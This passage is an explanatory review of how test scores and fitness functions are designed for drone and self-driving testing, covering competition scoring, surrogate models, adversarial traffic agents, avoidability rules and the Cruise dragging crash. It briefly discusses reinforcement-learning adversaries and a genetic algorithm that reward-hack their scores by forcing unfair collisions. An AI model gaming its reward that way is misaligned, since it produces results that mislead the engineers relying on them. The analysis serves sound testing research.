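A set's score depended heavily on how many tests it contained. To save time, the organisers ran only 20 random tests from each set and gave every other test half the average score of those 20. TUMB's largest set had 151 tests, so the 131 unrun tests accounted for 77% of its points. The organisers applied a penalty for similar flights to the whole score, but could check similarity only among the 20 tests they ran.

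In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) later re-scored three of the missions and counted the critical tests, in which the drone came within 1.5 m of a box. Among the tests the organisers ran, TAIiST had 19 critical tests and scored 2.81, while CAMBA had 8 and scored 15.00. CAMBA always used two boxes and submitted more tests, and its close passes may have been closer. An engineer who wanted to study as many unsafe flights as possible would probably have preferred TAIiST.

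### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the organisers fixed the problem with large sets by scoring only 20 tests per tool, which the tool itself selected. They also halved the number of simulations to 100 per mission. The final ranking combined a tool's rank for failures (75%) with its rank for diversity (25%). Diversity was lower the more the areas of different tests overlapped.

This diversity score favoured small sets. It adds up the overlap of all pairs of tests but divides by the number of tests, which grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. If every pair overlaps by 5% and each pair is counted once, five tests have 10 pairs and score 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.90, while twenty tests have 190 pairs and score 1 − 9.5/20 = 0.53. In the re-scored results, a tool called TGen-UQ ranked ahead of PALM, although only 2 of the 17 tests it submitted over three missions were critical, compared with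 40 of PALM's 60. Diversity was only part of the reason, since PALM's failure scores were also low on two of the missions.

The overall winner in 2025 relied more on knowledge of the drone's planner than on search. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, noticed that the planner tends to choose headings close to the goal's direction. They place a box across the route so that one third sticks out on one side and two thirds on the other. The drone takes the shorter way round and then turns back towards the goal. A second, longer box, close to the first and at a right angle to it, forces the drone into a tight S-shaped path between them. The tool varies the boxes' sizes and positions at random and tries each layout in a simplified simulator before using the full one.

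Many of the resulting failures may have the same cause, the planner's tendency to choose certain headings. The diversity score would not show this because it compares only the positions of the boxes, so the same arrangement of boxes in another part of the area counts as a completely different test.

In 2026, failures counted for 50% of the score, and the organisers split diversity into two measures worth 25% each. Input diversity is higher when the boxes cover a lot of different ground and vary in size, while output diversity is higher when the flight paths differ from one another. The two measures can rank tools in opposite orders. On one mission, the tool by Shrinah and colleagues scored 32.76 for input diversity and 2.41 for output diversity, while TLQD scored 4.74 and 39.62. Very different layouts can evidently make the drone fly in much the same way. Output diversity is probably the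 better sign that a tool has found several weaknesses, since it measures what the drone does, but one weakness can still produce many different paths.

The stated goal in the 2026 call for entries, ICST's *UAV Testing Competition*, is also broader than the scoring. It is to find layouts that cause crashes or significant deviations from the flight path. The avoidance software often should deviate, and a deviation earns no failure points unless the drone also comes close to a box.

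### Predicting the clearance

A single flight can take several minutes to simulate, so some tools first estimate its outcome. AmbieGen, which came fifth in 2024, used a separate route planner and favoured layouts that needed a longer path, assuming these would be harder for the drone. In 2026, Shrinah and colleagues published a surrogate model that predicts the drone's clearance, its smallest distance from a box, directly from the layout.

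The surrogate is a small neural network that takes ten numbers giving the size, position and rotation of two boxes. Shrinah and colleagues trained and validated it on 2,716 simulated layouts, all on a single straight route. To use it on another mission, their tool picks one leg of the route, then shifts and rotates the layout so that the leg lines up with the training route. The tool generates many random layouts and keeps those with the lowest predicted clearance. It then swaps in others that make the set more varied, as long as their predicted clearance is below 1.5 m. The tool runs only the final set in the full simulator.

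Of 900 layouts simulated this way, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with 265 of 2,716 (about 10%) from the random generator that produced the training data. The tool would have ranked first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules.

The 42% leaves out the cost of training. Counting the training layouts, the tool needed 3,616 simulations to find its 375 critical tests on the competition missions. At a rate of 10%, random generation would have found about 353 with the same number. The surrogate therefore pays off only if testers reuse it on many missions, and its predictions were worse on some missions than on others:

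| Mission | Times the route crosses the area with boxes | Prediction error | Critical layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training route, validation layouts | 1 | 0.50 m | – |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

The errors are root mean squares, which give large mistakes extra weight. On CS2 and CS5 they are almost as large as the 1.5 m limit. Shrinah and colleagues explain that on these missions the drone flies through the area more than once, so it can approach the boxes again from another direction. The network learned from a single straight flight and has no input that describes the other legs.

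Selection probably adds to the error. The validation layouts were random, but the tool chose the competition layouts for their low predictions, and a prediction can be low because the drone really comes close or because the network is wrong. If 1,000 layouts all left the drone exactly 2 m of room, and the network's errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the lowest prediction would typically be around 0.4 m. The tool would pick that layout as a near-crash, although it would be no more dangerous than the other 999. The harder a search optimises the prediction, the more it selects for the network's mistakes, which is the first of the two effects of Goodhart's law described at the start.

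Here the search optimises a network's prediction of clearance, which is a proxy for danger. The prediction can be wrong, and clearance can be a poor measure of danger. More training data would reduce the first error but not the second, because even a perfect prediction of clearance would not distinguish a hovering drone from a crashing one.

After the final simulations, the tool could discard layouts that the network had wrongly selected. Of the 900 selected layouts, 452 left the drone at least 1.5 m of room and another 73 ran out of time. But the tool never simulates layouts that the network wrongly predicts to be safe, which probably include some where the drone easily passes a box on the first leg and hits it on the way back.

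## Highway traffic: which collisions count against the system

The drone competition awards points for a small clearance and ignores speed. On a motorway, ignoring speed would lead a search to the wrong tests, because a gap of 8 m is comfortable in a traffic jam and far too small at 90 km/h. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019), in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore argued against searching for the smallest gap. Their replacement accounts for speed but does not identify who caused the gap to shrink. If another driver swerves in front of a car too late for it to brake, the collision may not reveal a fault in the system under test.

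### The gap a car needs

Hauer and colleagues compare the actual gap at each moment with the gap the car needs at that moment:

score = smallest value of (actual gap − required gap) during the run

The search minimises this score. A positive score is the room the car had to spare at its worst moment, and a negative score means it came closer than it should have, so zero can serve as the oracle's limit.

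The required gap can come from any model of safe driving. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, a method for testing motorway driving, assume that both cars brake as hard as they can:

required gap = follower's braking distance − leader's braking distance + follower's speed × reaction time + margin

A braking distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. Suppose the leader drives at 20 m/s and the follower at 25 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², the reaction time is 0.2 s and the margin is 5 m:

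62.5 − 40 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 m

Here is that case beside one in slow traffic, with invented gaps:

| | Slow traffic | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed | 5 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Follower's speed | 5 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Actual gap | 8 m | 20 m |
| Required gap | 6 m | 32.5 m |
| Actual minus required | 2 m | −12.5 m |

A search for the smallest gap would prefer the first test, in which nothing is wrong. A search on the difference prefers the second.

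The required gap depends heavily on the assumed reaction time and braking rates. Humeniuk and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.2 s because of reports that automated systems react in about 0.1 s. With a reaction time of 2 s, the required gap in the motorway example would be 77.5 m. With 0.2 s and both cars driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the braking distances cancel out and the required gap is only 11 m, which the follower covers in less than 0.4 s. If the leader could brake at 7 m/s² and the follower only at 5 m/s², the same two cars would need a gap of nearly 37 m.

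### Getting the scenario into the right form

The manoeuvre the tester wants to examine never happens in many randomly generated scenarios. Hauer and colleagues give an example with three other cars and ten numbers: a starting position, a starting time and a target speed for each car, and the moment when one of them changes lanes. The ego vehicle should come up behind a slow car and move to the middle lane behind a second car, while a third car moves into the same lane behind it. With most combinations of these numbers, the ego vehicle stays in its lane, pulls out ahead of the wrong car, or changes lanes several seconds too early or too late.

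Their templates turn each of these conditions into a distance. For position, it is how many metres the ego vehicle is on the wrong side of another car. For timing, it is how many seconds an event lies from the middle of the wanted time window. Large constants keep the stages in order:

- If the ego vehicle pulls out 30 m ahead of the car it should follow, the score is 100,000 + 30.
- If all positions are right but the timing is 4 s off, the score is 1,000 + 4.
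- If everything is right, the score is the actual gap minus the required gap, such as −12.5.

Approach level in ordinary programs and the three stages of FITEST use the same idea. The first condition, that the ego vehicle changes lanes, has only a constant penalty, which creates a plateau. Hauer and colleagues accept the plateau because many scenarios in their example already contain a lane change.

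They stress that such functions are difficult to derive correctly, and their own article contains a sign error. The printed template for keeping the ego vehicle behind another car penalises it for being behind, although the worked example later in the article has the correct signs.

Hauer and colleagues used the templates to write fitness functions for all 24 types of motorway collision and near-collision that an earlier analysis had identified in a large database of real driving. This is good evidence that the templates can describe such situations, but the article includes no comparison between the failures found with the templates and those found with a simpler score. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner (2021), in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, later adapted the templates to intersections.

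*From Conflicts to Collisions* also works in stages but doesn't prescribe the manoeuvre. It first searches for a scenario with as many different traffic conflicts as possible, such as two cars merging into one lane, then changes the vehicles in those conflicts to produce a collision.

### Rewarding another car for crashes

In these searches, the other cars follow a plan fixed before the run. With reinforcement learning, a program can instead control another car, the adversary, during the run, trying actions and learning which earn the most reward. Because the adversary can react to the ego vehicle, it can provoke failures that a fixed plan would miss.

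If every collision earns the same reward, however, the adversary can easily collect it by cutting in so close that no driver could react, or by braking hard directly in front of the ego vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is Goodhart's law again, with collisions used as a proxy for faults in the driving system. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize two earlier methods because their adversaries try so hard to get close to the ego vehicle, or to force it off its path, that they often drive unrealistically.

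Penalising the adversary for its own crashes only partly discourages it from ramming the ego vehicle. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns a reward of 1 if only the ego vehicle collides, 0.5 if both collide and −1 if only the adversary does. The adversary gets the full reward only if it makes the ego vehicle hit something else, but ramming the ego vehicle still gets it 0.5, which is more than the 0 it gets for driving past without incident.

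Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, give the adversary an ordinary driving program and let the learning algorithm choose only where it starts and where it is going. The adversary therefore can't learn to swerve into the ego vehicle, although the algorithm could still place it somewhere unfair. The reward includes several guards against this:

- A collision in the first second earns −1, because the adversary started too close.
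- A collision that is the ego vehicle's fault earns 1.
- Otherwise, if the ego vehicle's own motion brings its time to collision below 3 s, the run earns between 0.40 and 0.85, even if it ends in a collision that is not the ego vehicle's fault. Any other valid collision earns 0.
- In the remaining runs, coming close can earn up to 0.3, but only if the adversary has closed the distance by more than 1 m.

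The last condition stops the algorithm from earning the reward for closeness by placing the adversary beside the ego vehicle, where the two drive in parallel.

### Valid failures in Dynasto

Dynasto lets an adversary choose its own actions but rewards it mainly for collisions that pass a fairness check. The tests run in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, on a two-lane motorway with one adversary. At each step, the adversary can speed up, slow down, change lanes left or right, or keep its current speed and lane.

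After a collision, three rules written in signal temporal logic check the recording. They label the collision invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary did one of the following:

- It cut in ahead of the ego vehicle with less than the required gap.
- It braked ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane with less than the required gap.
- It accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

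All other collisions between the two vehicles are valid failures. In the example with speeds of 20 and 25 m/s, a cut-in at 40 m exceeds the required gap of 32.5 m, so the collision is valid if the adversary breaks no other rule. If the adversary cuts in at 15 m, the collision is invalid. With a reaction time of 2 s, both collisions would be invalid.

Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 hand-labelled scenarios, but the rules can still exclude real faults. The second rule makes a collision invalid if the gap was too small when the adversary began braking, even if the ego vehicle had closed the gap itself by tailgating. The third rule, as written, excludes a collision if the adversary accelerated behind the ego vehicle at any earlier point, even if the adversary then overtook safely and the ego vehicle ran into it much later.

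At each step where the gap is too small, the adversary's reward increases by the missing fraction of the required gap. For example, a gap of 16.25 m where 32.5 m is required adds 0.5. A valid collision adds 30, while an invalid one subtracts a fifth of the missing distance in metres, so cutting in at 15 m instead of 32.5 m subtracts 3.5.

An adversary could exploit this to some extent. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, the required gap is 10 m. An adversary that stays 6 m ahead earns 0.4 per step, or 16 over a full run of 40 steps, which is more than half the bonus for a valid collision. The published results count only valid collisions, so this behaviour would not inflate them, but it could waste part of the training.

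After training, Dynasto replays the adversary's successful action sequences from new starting positions, lanes, directions and speeds, while the ego vehicle reacts live. A genetic algorithm chooses these starting conditions, and the same reward serves as its fitness function.

### What Dynasto found

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers, both trained in the same simulator. Each method had 4,000 runs. Dynasto used 3,000 of them to train the adversary and 1,000 to vary the starting conditions.

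An earlier learning method that rewards all collisions equally found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixes the adversary's actions in advance. A learner using Dynasto's reward found more than either, so the reward probably mattered more than the adversary's ability to react during the run. Adding the search over starting conditions found 60% to 70% more valid failures according to the paper's summary, though the increase is about 78% for one of the controllers in its detailed results.

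The comparison somewhat favours Dynasto, because its own rules determine which failures are valid and the older method was not trained on them. The gain from varying the starting conditions is fairer evidence, since the learner in that comparison uses the same rules.

Dynasto also groups similar failures. It turns each recording into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and compares the sequences by edit distance. For each controller, about 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns.

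In some of these patterns, the ego vehicle changed lanes into the car beside it or failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. In others, it cut in too close ahead of the adversary, which then rear-ended it. An engineer can examine twelve patterns much more easily than 200 recordings, and twelve is probably closer to the number of underlying faults. But the number depends on how the grouping is tuned, and one fault could produce several patterns.

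### More collisions, fewer avoidable ones

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to write the scenarios and reports how many of the resulting collisions the ego vehicle could have avoided. The tests use CARLA's built-in driving software on a map with long multi-lane roads. Every ten seconds, two other cars receive a new speed and a new target position around the ego vehicle. A small model, GPT-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time. When collisions stop becoming more frequent or happening earlier, a larger model, GPT-5-mini, writes guidance for the small model's next scenarios.

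Ghazal and colleagues compared this with two other methods. *PAFOT* uses a genetic algorithm to move the cars between the same positions, and ChatScene uses a language model to assemble scenarios from written descriptions but gets no feedback from the simulator. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Ego vehicle's target speed | Method | Tests that ended in a collision | Collisions per simulated hour | Avoidable share of collisions |
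|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | ChatScene | 52.4% | 42.5 | 23.6% |
| 60 mph | PAFOT | 77.7% | 161.8 | 30.9% |
| 60 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 91.1% | 127.7 | 39.8% |
| 48 mph | ChatScene | 75.7% | – | 78.7% |
| 48 mph | PAFOT | 80.5% | 197.1 | 30.8% |
| 48 mph | Teach-to-Crash | 90.5% | 144.7 | 80.3% |

PAFOT found the most collisions per hour at both speeds, but fewer than a third of them were avoidable. Its hourly rate also varied widely between runs. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that some runs converged on placing a car right next to the ego vehicle, which produced bursts of almost instant collisions. If so, the genetic algorithm exploited its score in the same way as the adversaries that were rewarded for any crash did.

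Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough number of avoidable collisions per hour. At 60 mph, PAFOT and Teach-to-Crash are practically equal, with about 50 and 51. Teach-to-Crash has a clear advantage only at 48 mph, where it finds about 116 and PAFOT finds about 61.

Teach-to-Crash also had an advantage over PAFOT in finding avoidable collisions. Its instructions to the small model include a preference for them, and the model's input includes which of its recent collisions were labeled avoidable. PAFOT's fitness function does not include this preference.

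### Does the avoidability rule work?

Ghazal and colleagues look at the last two seconds before the impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in that time, the ego vehicle had either:

- at least 5 m of free space to the side, or
- more clear road ahead than its speed squared divided by 13, plus 1.5 m.

The second condition uses the stopping distance at a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², with a small margin. Ghazal and colleagues describe these thresholds as heuristic and treat the label as weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

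A simple check is to drive at a steady speed towards a stationary car with no free space to the side:

| Speed | Clear road the rule requires | Distance to the car two seconds before impact | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph (26.8 m/s) | 56.8 m | 53.6 m | Unavoidable |
| 48 mph (21.5 m/s) | 36.9 m | 42.9 m | Avoidable |

Even if the stationary car had been visible for half a kilometre, the rule would still classify the collision as unavoidable at 60 mph. The label changes at about 56 mph, between the two speeds in the experiment. This may explain part of the jump in the avoidable share for ChatScene and Teach-to-Crash, but it can't explain all of it, because it affects only collisions with stationary or nearly stationary cars, and PAFOT's share did not change.

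The rule has a bigger problem when the car ahead is moving. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s, 10 m behind a car doing a steady 20 m/s, and at these speeds would hit it in two seconds. The rule requires almost 50 m of clear road, enough to stop completely, so it classifies the collision as unavoidable unless there is space to the side. But the ego vehicle only has to slow to the other car's speed, and braking gently at 1.25 m/s² would be enough.

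The rule can also label a collision avoidable when the system had too little time to react. Five metres of free space to the side is enough, even if the space opens up a tenth of a second before impact. The second condition would probably also hold if another car swerved into the lane half a second before the collision, because the road ahead would have been clear a moment earlier. Dynasto would reject that collision as an unsafe cut-in.

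The share of avoidable collisions also depends on which software drives the ego vehicle. When Ghazal and colleagues used a version of the end-to-end model TransFuser in the 60 mph setup, Teach-to-Crash's share rose from 39.8% to 84.1%. They did not run the other two methods with TransFuser.

### Replaying the last two seconds

A more direct test of avoidability is to rerun the situation with the ego vehicle driving differently. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues call a collision avoidable if the same driving system avoids it with a different configuration. Searching for the collision and the alternative configuration together worked better than finding a collision first and then searching for a configuration that avoids it. The two-step search sometimes found only collisions so severe that no configuration could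 prevent them, as one would expect when a search rewards only severity.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewound each collision by two seconds, an allowance based on human reaction times. They then tried up to 100 other settings of the same planner. If none avoided the collision, they handed control to a separate program trained to choose the action with the lowest predicted risk.

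The tests took place at a junction rather than on a motorway. In one scene, an oncoming car turned across the ego vehicle's path, and in the other, a car crossed from the side. Other road users came from a set of 50 learned driving programs that behaved either much alike or very differently. Each row covers 15,000 simulations:

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the safer program | Not avoided |
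|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning car | Alike | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Turning car | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing car | Alike | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing car | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 134 (26%) remained. Some of them happened because another car left its course and drove straight at the ego vehicle. The other drivers' training discouraged collisions, so unfair tests can also arise without an adversary.

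A rerun that avoids the collision also helps engineers find the fault. In one case, the car ahead stopped on a corner. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner considered only cars within a certain angle. A wider angle should have prevented that collision, but it might make the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily elsewhere.

A successful rerun proves that the collision was avoidable in the simulator, at least from two seconds before it, but a failed rerun doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, because other settings or another program might have avoided it. The vehicles were limited to 2 m/s, roughly walking pace, so the proportions are weak evidence about motorway traffic.

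### Rules about fault

At-fault rules are easier to compute because they mostly look at where the vehicles touched. Wu and colleagues blame the ego vehicle if its front edge hit the other vehicle while it was moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, go through a list and use the first item that applies:

1. If the ego vehicle had stopped, it is not at fault.
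2. If the other road user had stopped, the ego vehicle is at fault.
3. If the other road user hit it from behind, it is not at fault, unless it was reversing.
4. If its front hit the other road user, it is at fault.
5. If the contact was at the side, it is at fault if it hit a pedestrian or cyclist, was in more than one lane, or had left the drivable area.

These rules can reach the opposite verdict to Dynasto's:

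| Collision | Humeniuk and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Theodoridis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in far too close, and the ego vehicle hits it | Invalid | Ego vehicle at fault | Ego vehicle at fault |
| The ego vehicle tailgates and hits the car ahead when it brakes | Invalid | Ego vehicle at fault | Ego vehicle at fault |
| The ego vehicle pulls in too close, and the car behind hits it without accelerating | Valid | Not at fault | Not at fault |

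Most people would probably agree with Dynasto about the first and third collisions and with the at-fault rules about the second. The at-fault rules go wrong because the point of contact doesn't show who created the danger. Dynasto considers earlier behaviour, but only the adversary's.

Fault rules can also have less effect than intended. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) scores a driving program at zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The formula appears to exempt collisions that are someone else's fault. But every collision ends the run, so a program whose car is hit by another driver on the way fails to reach its goal and still scores zero.

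### When most failures are avoidable

How much a filter matters depends on how the testers produced the failures. Theodoridis and colleagues tested six driving models without searching for difficult cases. They took camera images from 4,273 real driving scenes, inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the ego vehicle's path 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds ahead, and checked whether the models changed their plans.

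They then counted the cases in which even braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision for which the ego vehicle was at fault. These occurred only with objects half a second ahead, where they made up 22% of the cases in one data set and 28% in the other. Leaving them out changed the models' measured improvement in safety by at most 0.2 percentage points, mainly because the models avoided almost none of the collisions at that distance. Unavoidable collisions therefore can't explain the models' poor results, since even in the best result, for a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the plan was unsafe 62% of the time.

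The arithmetic for a stationary object agrees with this count. A car that starts braking at 8 m/s² half a second before it would hit the object stops in time only if it is driving below 29 km/h. With a full second, the limit is 58 km/h, and no car in the scenes was going faster than 40 km/h. But the count allows no time to react. Adding Dynasto's 0.2 s would lower the 29 km/h limit to 17 km/h, so more of the cases would be unavoidable.

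In Teach-to-Crash's 60 mph setup, by contrast, most collisions from all three methods counted as unavoidable with CARLA's driving software. The avoidability rule is crude, but a high share is plausible for a search that aims for collisions. Situations where the ego vehicle cannot avoid a crash produce collisions most reliably, so they accumulate unless the scoring discourages them.

### What the filters throw away

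All these filters are proxies too. They approximate a judgement about whether a good driver would have prevented the collision, and most are based only on the last moments before it or on a single manoeuvre.

A careful driver often acts earlier. If a car in the next lane is quickly catching up with a slow lorry, it will probably pull out, so a careful driver eases off before it does. A driving system that keeps its speed may end up 15 m behind the car with no time to brake. Dynasto would label the collision invalid because the other car cut in too close. Rewinding by two seconds might not help if the time to ease off was five seconds before the impact. The filter would then discard a test that shows the system failing to anticipate the lane change.

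The same problem affects the half-second cases in ReactBench-AD. The ego vehicle's speed comes from a real drive in which nobody was standing in the road. A driver who saw someone there would normally have slowed well before the last half second. Whether the collision is avoidable therefore depends partly on when the test starts.

*Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how Waymo tests its driverless system in scenarios where another road user creates the danger and the car has to take urgent evasive action. A filter based only on fault could remove many of these tests, even though passengers would want the car to pass them.

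Better definitions may reduce the problem. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) observe that existing studies lack a principled way to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and propose benchmarks that separate them formally. But a formal definition still depends on assumptions about how early a driver should recognise a danger, how quickly the car reacts and how hard it can brake. As seen with the required gap, changing the reaction time alone can turn a valid failure into an invalid one.

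For now, it seems safer to use avoidability to decide which collisions engineers examine first, and to keep the rest. Replaying a sample of the rejected collisions from five or ten seconds before impact would show how many an earlier reaction could have prevented.

Some unavoidable collisions are also worth studying for how the car behaves in them. Stoler and colleagues selected about 144 crash scenarios from about 1,000 surveillance videos of real accidents, leaving out unavoidable collisions, poor recordings and videos with too little footage before the crash. They value the remaining crashes partly because some drivers brake or swerve to reduce the severity of an impact they can no longer prevent. A driving system can do the same, and its behavior after the impact can also matter. A test that discards every unavoidable collision doesn't measure either behavior.

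## A real crash: harm that a distance measure does not see

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. A search that scores distance would treat this crash as complete when the taxi first touched her, and a simulation that ends at the first collision would never reach the pull-over.

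In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings from both documents. He recommends assuming that they present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible, since the company commissioned them to regain trust. Exponent's analysis is also heavily redacted.

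### The crash second by second

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The speed limit was 25 mph. Times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

| Time | What happened | Cruise car's speed | What its software did |
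|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She stepped into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph | Predicted that she would cross its lane, and kept accelerating |
| −5.3 s | She left the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph | Kept accelerating |
| −4.7 s | She stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | about 15 mph | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider that they might collide |
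| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | Predicted that neither would enter its lane |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 m) short of the point of contact | 18.4 mph | Tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car began to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph | Detected an obstacle, but no longer classified it as a pedestrian |
| 0 s | The front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
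| 0.23 s | The left front wheel ran over her | – | – |
| 1.78 s | The car stopped | 0 | Chose to pull over |
| 1.83 s | The car set off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph | Did not track her under the car |
| 5.8 s | The wheels had been turning at different rates | – | Entered a fault mode and began to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good | 0 | – |

The software recorded a side impact because the collision detector relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. Only her raised leg was visible, and it was bent towards the next lane. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it was supposed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on.

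Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The wrong location estimate and the map error were enough to make the car drag a pedestrian along the road during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Koopman writes that the pull-over "undoubtedly led to a severe increase in pedestrian injury", although neither he nor Exponent identifies which injuries occurred in each of the crash's three stages.

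### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 s before contact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to land would have had no time to recognise her before braking. A system that reacted to the Nissan hitting her would have had about two seconds to spare. In its summary, Exponent nevertheless states that even this reaction might not have prevented the collision, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation.

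Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It allowed 2 to 3 s to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 s to brake. Together these exceed the 2.9 s available, but adding them overstates the distance needed, because a braking car covers about half as much ground as it would in the same time at full speed. From the speeds in the table, the Cruise car was about 23 m from the point of contact when the Nissan hit her. A driver who reacted in 2 s would have needed about 20 m to stop, and one who reacted in 3 s about 28 m. Some attentive drivers could therefore have stopped in time if they had braked in response to the crash in the next lane.

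Whether this counts as an avoidable collision depends on when timing starts, as it did for the motorway tests. The pull-over can be judged without choosing a start time, because the car had already stopped. Exponent agrees that an alert driver would not have moved again without checking what had happened.

### What the scores would record

Time to collision gives almost no warning of this crash. While the pedestrian was in the Nissan's lane, she was not on a collision course with the Cruise car, so the value was infinite. When she landed in front of the Cruise car, the value dropped to about 6.55 m ÷ 8.2 m/s = 0.8 s. A search would have had no gradient to follow from ordinary crossings to this crash. The time to collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian gave an earlier warning, but most of the scores described so far measure only conflicts that involve the ego vehicle.

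Minimum distance falls more gradually but reaches zero at first contact and stays there. The following table compares the real crash with three alternatives. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. The 100 feet is the Quinn Emanuel report's figure for how far the car might have gone if it had not detected the odd wheel movement:

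| Version of the crash | Minimum distance | Speed at first contact | Distance driven after the first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0 | 18.6 mph | 20 feet |
| With the updated software | 0 | 18.6 mph | 0 |
| Without the wheel-slip detection | 0 | 18.6 mph | up to 100 feet |
| Braking requested 0.78 s before contact | just above 0 | no contact | 0 |

The first three versions get the same distance score, so a team using that score could not tell the faulty software from the repaired software. The fourth, in which the car does not touch her, scores only slightly better. If the score also includes speed at the closest point, as in the valet parking study, it separates the fourth version from the others but does not separate the first three from one another.

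### Scoring the pull-over

To rank these versions correctly, a test has to continue after the collision. It also has to use the simulator's record of where the person is, because the car's own software had lost track of her. One possible requirement is that once the car has hit a person and stopped, its speed stays below 0.5 mph. Under this requirement, the real crash has a robustness value of 0.5 − 7.7 = −7.2, and the repaired version has a value of 0.5. Measuring the distance driven with a person against or under the car would distinguish a 20-foot drag from a 100-foot one.

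That requirement measures the failure well but doesn't help a search find it, because every car that stays put gets the same value. A staged score could help, as in the tests of driving features that override one another. It could first measure the distance to the pedestrian, then how far the estimated point of impact is from the true one, and finally any movement after the stop. Since the car chose between staying put and pulling over, a tester with access to the code could also use branch distance on the conditions for that choice.

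The test result also depends on the simulator. A simulator that gives the driving software exact positions, like the fast one in SimFusion, would have supplied the position of the person in front of the car, so the car would have stayed put and the test would have passed. Finding this fault requires simulated lidar that the car's body can block and a simulated person who can lie on the road. Many driving simulators move pedestrians as upright figures and don't model what happens to them under a car.

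Testers would also have to allow the scenario. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it unrealistic, or an "insane hypothetical", to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash. A filter for realistic tests written by people with that view would probably have removed the scenario. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its driving data and running extensive simulations. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault beforehand.

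The recall covered 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote in its notice that the additional movement caused by the fault increased the risk of injury or another crash.

### Waymo cars in closed lanes

A driving system can also endanger people without hitting anyone. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

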